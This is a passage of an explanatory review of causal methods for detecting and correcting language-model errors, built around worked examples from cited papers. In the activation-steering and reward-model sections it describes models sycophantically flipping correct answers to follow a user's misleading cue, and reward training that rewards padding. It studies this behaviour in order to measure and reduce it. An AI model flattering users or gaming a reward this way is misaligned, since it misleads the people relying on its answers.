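(1/n) Σ [P_f(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] Yᵢ,

where Yᵢ is the rating of text Xᵢ. Take two texts, A and B, that each go to half of the readers and get average ratings of 0.8 and 0.4. If the language model writes A 90% of the time, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is ½ × 1.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76, which equals 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4. Training the language model to raise this estimate is causal preference optimization.

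The doubly robust form adds a second model, ĝ, that predicts ratings. It averages the predictions over texts from f and then uses the randomised data to correct their errors:

(1/n) Σ [P_f(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] (Yᵢ − ĝ(Xᵢ)) + average of ĝ(X) for X from f.

Suppose ĝ wrongly predicts 0.5 for both texts. The average prediction is 0.5, and the correction is ½ × 1.8 × 0.3 − ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the total is again 0.76. The estimate is unbiased if either P_R or ĝ is right. Since a randomised study supplies P_R, developers can train ĝ on confounded ratings without biasing the result. Informative predictions also reduce the variance of the estimate if there are many generated texts.

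Both forms need overlap, meaning that f must never write a text that had no chance of reaching a reader. Taken literally, this fails whenever f writes a text outside the collection, where P_R is zero. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice, because developers usually fine-tune the model on similar texts first. The weights can still vary enormously. If f gives each token of a 100-token text a probability 10% higher than the comparison distribution does, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Lin and colleagues report that their methods beat the baselines and that the doubly robust form handled strong confounding.

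Random assignment removes confounding between readers and texts, but it does not separate the features within a text. If readers rate padded answers higher, padding is a cause of their ratings, and causal preference optimization will encourage it.

AI judges add a bias of their own, since they often favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct for this with a small set of pairs that people have labelled too. They calculate the DPO loss on the large AI-labelled set and subtract the estimated bias,

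(1/n) Σ wᵢ [loss with the AI label − loss with the human label],

where the weight wᵢ allows for differences in how the two sets of answers arose. As a simplified example with equal weights, suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people do so 60% of the time on the same pairs. The correction takes 10 points off the AI judge's rate everywhere. This works only if the weights are accurate and the human-labelled pairs cover the same kinds of answer. Xia and colleagues report results close to those of training entirely on human labels, which also means that the method retains people's own preference for length.

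### When a longer answer is better

All attempts to remove length bias face the objection that length sometimes matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than creative writing, and that complete answers are rarely short. Suppose 80% of long proofs and 40% of short ones are complete, and a reward model gives 1 to complete proofs and 0 to the rest. The model never uses length, but its average reward is 0.8 for long proofs and 0.4 for short ones, so the independence penalty would still apply. The conditional version helps only as far as the preference labels identify the complete proofs.

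The counterfactual is hard to define. A 100-word proof can be cut to 50 words by removing repetition or by removing a necessary step. Invariance to length makes sense for the first edit but is harmful for the second, so the definition of T(z) has to specify that the content stays the same. Crome comes closer to making this distinction because it never treats length as an error in itself.

Shinoda and colleagues tested a cruder approach, a length penalty that subtracts one point of reward for every 1,000 characters. In all four combinations of reward model and language model, the penalty lowered the ordinary win rate but raised the length-adjusted one. Either it removed useful content or GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, favored longer responses regardless of content, and win rates alone cannot show which.

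### Effects on false statements

The most direct evidence comes from mathematics, where a wrong final answer is a false statement. On MATH, Yang and colleagues' language model was right 53.3% of the time before reinforcement learning, 50.1% after training with an ordinary reward model and 56.1% after training with CausalRM. On GSM8K, the figures were 80.4%, 85.5% and 91.8%. The improvements are substantial, but calculation errors have little to do with flattery. Srivastava and colleagues also report more correct answers on GSM8K when they used Crome to choose among several solutions.

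Evidence on factual questions is more limited. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. CausalRM scored the better answer higher in 66.2% of TruthfulQA pairs, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary reward model, but this tests the reward model rather than the language model that writes the answers. Shinoda and colleagues tested the language models, using a version of TruthfulQA that measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers in a list. CIRM had a very small effect, changing the scores by +1.0, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.4 points in the four combinations.

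Wang and colleagues did not measure false statements. They could do so by adapting their flattery experiment so that the user suggests a wrong answer, then counting how often the model endorses it.

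## Predicting errors from causal variables inside the model

A better reward model changes what a language model learns. After training, anyone with access to the weights can also intervene on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. CIRM did this to a reward model by holding neurons at their median values. Researchers have used similar interventions on language models to predict which answers are wrong and sometimes to correct them.

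### Copying an activation from one run to another

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies part of an activation from one run (the source) into the other (the base) and lets the base run continue. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare this to debugging, where a programmer pauses a program at the same line on two inputs, copies a variable's value from one run to the other and resumes. If the output changes as the copied value implies, the variable controls the output.

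In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) apply the technique to five tasks. In one of them, PriceTag, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The hypothesised causal graph has two mediators, P and Q. P is true if the price is above the lower limit, and Q is true if it is below the upper one. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.

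Suppose the base prompt has limits of $5 and $10 and an item priced at $7, so P and Q are both true. The source prompt has limits of $8 and $12 and an item priced at $6, so P is false. If an activation holds P, copying it from the source run into the base run should change the base answer from "yes" to "no". If it holds the price instead, the model would compare $6 with the base limits and still answer "yes". A "no" is therefore evidence that the activation holds the result of the comparison.

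A network has no labelled slot for P, whose value is usually spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a small set of directions, called a subspace, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h_new = h_base + Π(h_source − h_base),

where h is an activation and Π projects a vector onto the subspace. In two dimensions, let the subspace be the direction (0.6, 0.8), the base activation (5, 0) and the source activation (0, 10). Their components along the direction are 3 and 8. The swap produces (8, 4), which has the source's component of 8 along the direction and keeps the base's component at right angles to it.

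Training adjusts the directions, but not the language model, to maximize the share of swaps that give the answer the causal graph predicts. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues located P around layers 8 to 10 and Q around layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. The model also seemed to answer "no" without checking the upper limit whenever the price was below the lower one.

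A swap combines parts of two activations, and the result may be a state the model never normally enters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a check for this in experiments on Gemma 3, where the altered activations stayed within the range of natural variation between prompts. Changes of similar size at a neighbouring token also had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption could not explain the result. Each new experiment needs its own check.

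### Turning the swap into an error detector

Huang and colleagues assume that a model which answers reliably does so by computing the right intermediate variables. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether it has computed them for a new prompt:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, to serve as bases.
2. Run the model on the new prompt.
3. Copy the activation that should hold the causal variable into each base.
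4. Count how often the base's answer becomes what the causal graph predicts.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to a new PriceTag prompt, which implies that P is true. Copying the activation for P from this prompt into ten base prompts where P is false and Q is true should change all ten answers from "no" to "yes". If only four change, the activation does not clearly hold the value "true", and the model may have reached "yes" in some other way.

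The expected value of P can come from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it. Anyone who can calculate the expected value from the numbers in the prompt can also calculate the right answer, and doesn't need a detector. For a task like PriceTag, the method is useful only if the expected value comes from the model's answer.

Value probing takes less compute because it requires no swaps once the subspace is known. A linear classifier is trained to predict the variable's value from the subspace, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value, so 0.99 suggests that the model's answer is correct, while 0.55 suggests that it may be wrong.

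The baselines were the model's own confidence and correctness probes, which learn from examples of both right and wrong answers. For the out-of-distribution test, Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, and Llama's accuracy on PriceTag fell from 96% to 91%. Their test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUROC scores were:

| Detector | Dollar sign | Lira sign |
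|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe on the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The correctness probes scored best on familiar prompts but dropped the most on new ones. Even the probe on the causal variables dropped by 0.26, so reading the right part of the network was not enough to prevent the drop. Correctness probes probably learn what mistakes about dollar prices look like, while the two causal methods learn only what "true" and "false" look like. Counterfactual simulation also depended on the form of the output. A version that used token probabilities, without working out whether the text meant "yes" or "no", scored only 0.624 with the lira sign.

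The other tasks were picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction to hide knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten kinds of shift and improved the average AUROC across all ten by 13.84% over earlier methods.

In the city task, the advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores grew as the shift became harder. The prompt gave two cities with their country and then asked about a city elsewhere. When the example cities were both in Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (AUROC 0.933 against 0.932). When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation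 stayed at 0.931.

Huang and colleagues understood only part of how the model answers the exam questions. They knew that it computes the position of its chosen answer in the list, but not how it solves problems in algebra or law. In one of their examples, the model answered an algebra question correctly when the options were labelled A to D and incorrectly when they were labelled Alpha to Delta. A position variable may help detect that kind of error, but is little help with errors in the algebra itself. On ordinary exam questions, confidence predicted errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.810 against 0.785).

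Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides a counterexample. Across a population of trained models, certain attention patterns predicted which models would generalise by a hierarchical rule, although the causal analysis suggested that the patterns suppressed this kind of generalisation. A feature that correlates with a behaviour without producing it can therefore be a good predictor, provided that whatever links the two still holds on the unseen data.

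### The same methods on computer code

Campos and colleagues tested both causal methods on a harder problem. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged whether their own programs were correct, and the detectors had to predict whether each verdict was right. The table shows AUROC when the programming language stayed the same and when it changed between Python, C++ and Java:

| Detector | Qwen3-Coder, same → new language | gpt-oss, same → new language |
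|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.808 → 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods again performed better, with value probing ahead of the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. Changing the benchmark lowered scores more than changing the language. All the trained detectors for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5 when they were trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries.

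Campos and colleagues also compared the learned subspace with random ones of the same size. On new languages, value probing scored 0.70 to 0.75 with Qwen3-Coder's learned subspace and 0.48 to 0.61 with random ones, so the choice of directions matters, not just their number. But a subspace that controlled the verdict did not always predict errors well. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, yet value probing in those layers predicted errors barely better than chance (0.52 to 0.58).

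### CausalGaze and the links between tokens

*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that, unlike counterfactual simulation, does not require a causal graph of the task. The detector represents a question and its answer as a network of tokens, with activations at the nodes and attention weights as the links. An earlier detector, HaluGNN, did the same, but Kong and colleagues argue that many attention links are noise or reflect words that merely tend to occur together.

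Their causal graph is C → A → Y with another arrow C → Y. A is the attention, Y is the label (fact or hallucination), and C is an unnamed confounder. They want P(Y | H, do(A)), where H stands for the activations. Since adjusting for every possible confounder would be impractical, they estimate how sensitive the detector is to each link:

S = |A × ∂L/∂A|,

where L is the detector's loss, its error on the true label plus a small penalty. The gradient ∂L/∂A gives the effect of a tiny change in the link, and multiplying by A gives a rough estimate of the effect of removing it. A link with weight 0.30 and gradient 0.01 has a sensitivity of 0.003, while one with weight 0.05 and gradient 0.8 has a sensitivity of 0.04.

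A small network then computes a gate for each link from A and S and multiplies the link by that gate. With the published settings, each gate lies between 0 and 1, so it can only weaken a link, although Kong and colleagues say the gates also strengthen important ones. A graph neural network, which passes information along links, classifies the result. For one question, the method cut the link between "ideas" and "drugs" in a false answer and kept the link between "ideas" and "sources" in a true one.

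This procedure does not show that a link caused the hallucination, because it examines an answer the language model has already written and never reruns the model with the link removed. A large gradient means only that the detector relies on that link. If the detector has learned a shortcut from its training data, the shortcut's links will also have large gradients. The calculation also leaves out C, so it doesn't adjust for confounding. A causal test would weaken a link inside the language model while it writes and check whether the false answer disappears.

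Kong and colleagues do not explain what they use for the label y, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a fact, when the detector judges a new answer. If they used the true label, their scores are too high, because the sensitivities would reveal that label to the gates. For an ordinary classifier that gives an answer probability p of being a hallucination, the gradient of its error is (p − y) times the gradient of its raw score. If p is 0.9, every link's sensitivity is therefore nine times larger when the answer is true than when it is false.

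Taken at face value, the scores are only slightly better than those of HaluGNN (AUROC, HaluGNN → CausalGaze):

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.880 → 0.881 | 0.853 → 0.861 | 0.834 → 0.839 | 0.914 → 0.928 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.839 → 0.868 | 0.905 → 0.911 | 0.922 → 0.933 | 0.907 → 0.922 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.865 → 0.885 | 0.874 → 0.888 | 0.834 → 0.855 | 0.865 → 0.913 |

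CausalGaze leads in all twelve comparisons, by 0.016 on average, but in eight of them its lead is smaller than the margin of variation published with its own score. The headline gain of 3.3% on TruthfulQA does not hold for Llama 2, where the unrounded lead is 0.0002.

The gradients seem to help. Averaged over the same models and datasets, the F1 score was 0.81 with them, 0.77 when the gates used attention alone and 0.76 when random numbers replaced the gradients. However, leaked labels would produce the same pattern. When Kong and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on others, CausalGaze's average F1 was 3.6% higher than HaluGNN's. This is some evidence of robustness, though leaked labels could also explain it.

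### Subtracting the direction of a misleading cue

A third approach changes the answer itself. In the flattery experiment with reward models, the users' suggested answers were always right. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong suggestions, for example when a user adds "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" to a multiple-choice question.

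They studied seven such cues in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The others included irrelevant facts, wrongly answered examples and an invented earlier reply in which the model had already picked the wrong option. A prompt counted as flipped if the model was right without the cue but followed the cue when it was present, and as resisted if the model was right both times. The bias direction is the difference between the average activations in the two groups,

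d = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖.

To correct the model, Gupta and colleagues subtracted α × d from the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. They always tested the direction on a dataset they had not used to calculate it. For each model, they chose the α that corrected the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted ones right.

| Model | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers kept | Approximate net gain in accuracy |
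|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 5.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 3.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 1.6 points |

The figures in the last column come from applying the two percentages to the published numbers of flipped and resisted prompts. Qwen has the highest correction rate but the smallest net gain, because it resisted the cues far more often than it followed them. Correcting about 740 of its 3,669 flipped answers also spoils about 620 of its 11,892 resisted ones. These are rough estimates, since the published percentages are averages over datasets of different sizes.

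When the same questions were asked without the cues, the subtraction lowered accuracy from 100% to between 94% and 98%. For most of these models, this loss could outweigh the benefit unless misleading cues are common. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying the correction only when a detector finds signs of bias.

The intervention is still good evidence that the direction affects the answer, because subtracting a random direction of the same length corrected fewer than 5% of flipped answers. However, the direction is not entirely specific to one cue. With a stronger setting on Llama, subtracting each cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of flipped answers on average, and subtracting directions taken from other cues corrected 21.9%.

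Gupta and colleagues also investigated where the bias comes from. Before post-training, four of the five models almost never followed the cues. Llama, for example, flipped 11 answers before post-training and 5,953 after it. In OLMo, the only model with published intermediate versions, the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from demonstrations. Most of the bias therefore appeared before OLMo learned from any preference judgements, so a better reward model could not have prevented it, although one might help to undo it later.

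All these results are for single-letter answers given without reasoning. In a pilot study with chains of thought, the bias direction was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one for direct answers, so the correction may not work for models that reason before they reply.

### Requirements and untested conditions

None of these methods works on a model available only through a chat window or an API, because they all need its activations. Counterfactual simulation also needs a good hypothesis about how the model solves the task, which is easy to form for price limits but not for open-ended writing. It requires an extra run for every base, and Huang and colleagues did not try it on Llama 3 70B because of the compute required. CausalGaze adds less than 2 milliseconds per answer but needs labelled examples of true and false answers. The bias direction needs pairs of prompts with and without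 the cue.

No one has yet tested these methods on a model whose training data contained a misleading correlation of known strength. The closest tests put the correlation in the prompt. In one of Gupta and colleagues' cues, the example questions ending in "squares" shared an answer letter. Huang and colleagues used two cities in Suriname, which encouraged the model to repeat the country. A correlation in the training data could be harder to detect because it becomes part of what the model has learned.

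In the surname experiment, linear probes of the activations got worse as the correlation grew, and value probing uses the same kind of signal. Counterfactual simulation could also fail. If a surname ending in "kov" makes the model represent "Russia" as strongly as a memorized fact would, copying that activation into other prompts will produce "Russia" every time, and the guess will get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues similarly found that some variables in early layers strongly controlled the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. To catch a guess based on a surname, a detector would need a variable that represents whether the model has stored information about the person, rather than which birthplace it has selected.

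## Training a model to draw a causal graph before it answers

Developers can also train a model to write down causal variables, instead of looking for them in its activations. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models to draw a causal graph for each question, reason over it and then answer. They cite studies in which models with stronger causal reasoning produced fewer logically inconsistent hallucinations, and they expect training in causal reasoning to reduce hallucination. Those studies are correlational, so greater general ability could explain both the stronger causal reasoning and the fewer hallucinations.

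### One question about an alarm clock

The training questions come from CLadder, a benchmark whose questions are the output of a program that starts from causal graphs. In one of them, a husband's behaviour affects both his wife's behaviour and whether an alarm rings, and the wife's behaviour also affects the alarm:

| | Alarm rings if the wife doesn't set it | Alarm rings if the wife sets it | Chance that the wife sets it |
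|---|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set the alarm | 8% | 54% | 74% |
| Husband sets the alarm | 41% | 86% | 24% |

The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence through his wife. The training sample lists the variables X (husband), V (wife) and Y (alarm) and the arrows X → V, X → Y and V → Y. It then computes the direct effect, with the wife behaving as she does when her husband leaves the alarm alone:

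Σ_v P(v | X = 0) [P(ring | X = 1, v) − P(ring | X = 0, v)] = 0.26 × 0.33 + 0.74 × 0.32 = 0.32.

The direct effect is positive, so the answer is "yes". The total effect is only 0.10, because the wife sets the alarm less often when her husband does. But the answer depends only on the sign of the direct effect, and both differences in the sum are positive, so a model could weight them wrongly and still answer correctly.

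To produce the samples, Li and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each question with CLadder's graph and formula, and asked it to explain the solution in ordinary language. They kept the 6,357 samples whose final "yes" or "no" matched CLadder's answer. This check does not cover the graph or the reasoning, although DeepSeek-R1 had correct versions of both to work from. They then listed the nodes and arrows of each graph in about four different orders, which brought the total to 25,368 samples without adding new questions.

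Fine-tuning then trained the models to predict each token of these samples, along with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve their general abilities. Li and colleagues argue that this corrects reversed arrows and missing variables. The training objective penalises these errors in the same way as any other departure from the sample text, and nothing in it requires the answer to depend on the graph.

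### What CLadder and HaluEval measure

CLadder has 10,112 questions on three levels: associations, interventions and counterfactuals. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes some versions that use invented words or odd causal claims, such as that ear shape affects tar in the lungs, so that a model can't rely on common sense. Every question supplies the graph and the numbers, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) therefore describes CLadder as a test of formal reasoning in a closed setting. CLadder doesn't show whether a model would notice an unmentioned confounder. In early tests reported in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), GPT-4 scored highest, at 70.4%, with a prompt that guided it through the causal steps.

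HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations. *HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to generate the false samples. The model under test classifies each text as factual or hallucinated, and its score is the share it classifies correctly (*aiXamine*, 2025). A model could therefore improve its score without making fewer false statements of its own, and vice versa.

Li and colleagues used eight tasks. Three were the levels of CLadder, three were kinds of text from HaluEval (dialogue, question answering and summaries), and two were kinds of question from WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process such as the life cycle of a frog.

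### The gains on each benchmark

The five baselines were all ways of prompting the original models: a chain of thought, self-consistency, a prompt with explicit causal steps, and two methods that arrange reasoning steps in a tree or a graph. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same questions with only the final answers. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for the best prompt, for training on answers alone and for training with graphs:

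| Model | CLadder: prompt | CLadder: answers | CLadder: graphs | HaluEval: prompt | HaluEval: answers | HaluEval: graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 51.7 |

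Llama's 95.33% on CLadder is slightly above the human score of 94.8% reported in *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The difference is about as large as the sampling error on Li and colleagues' 1,906 test questions. Li and colleagues had also removed 189 questions as faulty, so the people and the model probably did not answer the same set. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the training explanations, had already scored 92.0% on a sample of 100 questions in Yu and colleagues' tests.

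Li and colleagues claim "10% improvements" on HaluEval in their abstract but don't define the figure. The gains over the best prompt are 3.2 percentage points for Llama, 0.2 for the DeepSeek model, 3.4 for Baichuan and 4.9 for Mistral. Only Mistral's gain reaches 10% in relative terms. In the conclusion, they report a reduction of "up to 11%", which fits Llama's 11.5-point lead over self-consistency, its weakest baseline.

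Guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval, since factual and hallucinated texts come in pairs. With one judgement for each of the 1,500 pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so after training with graphs, only Llama scores clearly above chance. On the question-answering part, all four trained models scored below 50%. ChatGPT reached 62.59% on that part in 2023, according to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025). Scores this low are weak evidence that causal training reduces hallucination.

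Training with graphs beat training on answers alone in every comparison, and Li and colleagues attribute the gain to structured causal reasoning. However, training on answers alone leaves out all the written reasoning, not just the graph. A fairer control would train the models on ordinary chains of thought for the same questions. Another control would keep the format but give each question the wrong graph.

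### Answering CLadder without the graph

A model can score well on CLadder by learning how its question generator works. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that you can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using superficial features of the text.

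They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and three other models on questions and answers alone. With 16,000 examples, every model scored above 94%, so a model can get close to Li and colleagues' 95% without graphs. Li and colleagues had far fewer distinct questions, and the graphs may have helped their models learn more from each one. Their test set used different stories and graphs from their training set, but patterns that the generator puts into every story still appear in both.

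Clarke and colleagues then removed information from the questions. Deleting the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities made the questions unanswerable, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one case, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0% over repeated trials.

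These results show that a high score doesn't require the graph, though a model might still use the graph when it is there. On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about chance. The random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench may also contain shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues did not test Li and colleagues' models, but anyone could delete the causal statements from the questions and see whether those models' accuracy falls.

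The trained models' output also raises doubts about whether they use the graph to reach their answers. In a published WIQA example, a model has to say what happens to a frog population if adult frogs stop laying eggs. In the graph it draws, the only arrow to the population comes from tadpole development. The model then contradicts the graph by treating tadpole survival as a second direct cause, and reaches the correct answer, "less", which is easy to reach without a graph. A direct test would be to reverse an arrow after the model has drawn it and let the model continue. If the answer stayed the same on questions where the arrow matters, then the graph did not produce it.

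### Rewarding coherence between question, reasoning and answer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, try to reward this kind of dependence during training. Their method, CE-PO, estimates three influences: of the question Z on the reasoning X, of the reasoning on the answer Y, and of the question on the answer directly. For each pair it computes

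J_AB = ∂ log P(B) / ∂E(A),

where E(A) stands for the embeddings of the tokens in A. J_AB measures how much a tiny change to A would alter the probability of B. For the direct influence of Z on Y, the method subtracts an estimate of the part that passes through the reasoning.

Superficial features such as length can also affect J. To remove their influence, the method shuffles the tokens of the source text, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the length and word frequencies. It computes J for four shuffled versions and subtracts the directions that dominate the results. Without this step, the model learned to write answers up to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

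The method then converts each corrected J into a score between 0 and 1,

S = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where the σs are the singular values of J, which give its strength along independent directions, largest first. Singular values of 3 and 1 give S = 9/10. But 0.003 and 0.001 give the same score, so S measures how concentrated an influence is, not how strong it is. An answer that barely depends on the reasoning could still earn a high score.

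The final reward combines the three scores with r, the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one:

R = (0.7 r^p + 0.1 S_ZX^p + 0.1 S_XY^p + 0.1 S_ZY^p)^(1/p), with p = 0.2.

If r is 0.9 and all three S scores are 0.5, R is 0.76. If the S scores fall to 0.1, R is 0.51, whereas an ordinary weighted average would be 0.66. The small p makes it harder for a good answer to compensate for low coherence.

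Wang and colleagues trained five models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, law, logic and CLadder. The better version of CE-PO beat the better version trained on r alone by 2 to 8 points on average. On CLadder, Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% before training, 39.1% after training on r alone and 45.0% after training with CE-PO. Both training runs used the same algorithm. Scores can fall below 50% on these yes-or-no questions because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also required valid reasoning.

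They also claim greater robustness to small counterfactual edits and to questions that swap correlation and causation. They report accuracy on whole test sets but don't compare answers to the same questions before and after an edit, so it is unclear how much CE-PO changes a model's response to perturbed inputs. Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth. A model that infers a birthplace from a surname, explains the inference and answers accordingly is coherent even if the birthplace is wrong. Only the accuracy term would penalise the error, and only on questions whose answers the developers know.

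### False causal links between events

News reports are a more natural test of causal concepts, because they don't come with a graph. In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), models read news reports and judged whether one event caused another. Human annotators had labeled half of the event pairs as causal. Asserting a causal link that the report doesn't support is a faithfulness hallucination.

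Zhao and colleagues publish overall accuracy and the gap in accuracy between causal and non-causal pairs, from which the two error rates follow:

| Model | Length of report | Non-causal pairs judged causal | Causal pairs judged non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Under 300 words | 32% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 600 to 1,000 words | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | Under 300 words | 10% | 56% |
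| Qwen2.5-14B | Under 300 words | 11% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Under 300 words | 60% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Under 300 words | 47% | 17% |

DeepSeek-R1 asserted a causal link in almost half of the non-causal pairs, although it had scored 92% on CLadder. The tasks differ, and annotators can disagree about causes in the news, but skill with explicit graphs did not ensure reliable causal judgements here. Training Qwen on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also seems to have passed on the tendency to assert causal links where there are none. With a chain of thought, GPT-3.5 asserted fewer false links but missed more real ones, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

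Zhao and colleagues conclude from GPT-3.5's explanations that it mistakes events mentioned together for cause and effect. To correct this, they ask GPT-3.5 and Qwen two questions, five times each: did the earlier event cause the later one, and would the later one have happened anyway? They infer a causal link if the first question gets a higher share of "yes" answers. Accuracy averaged 72.5% across reports of different lengths, compared with 69.1% for a simple vote between the two models. The counterfactual question seems to help, although the difference between the two shares isn't a proper estimate of a causal effect, because the first question already asks for a causal judgment.

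Even perfect causal judgement would not give a model a fact it lacks. The model could draw the right graph of ancestry, surname and birthplace and still answer "Russia" when asked where a stranger whose name ends in "kov" was born. Researchers could test whether causal training reduces such errors by repeating the surname experiment on models with and without that training, and comparing how often they invent a birthplace as the correlation between surname and birthplace grows.
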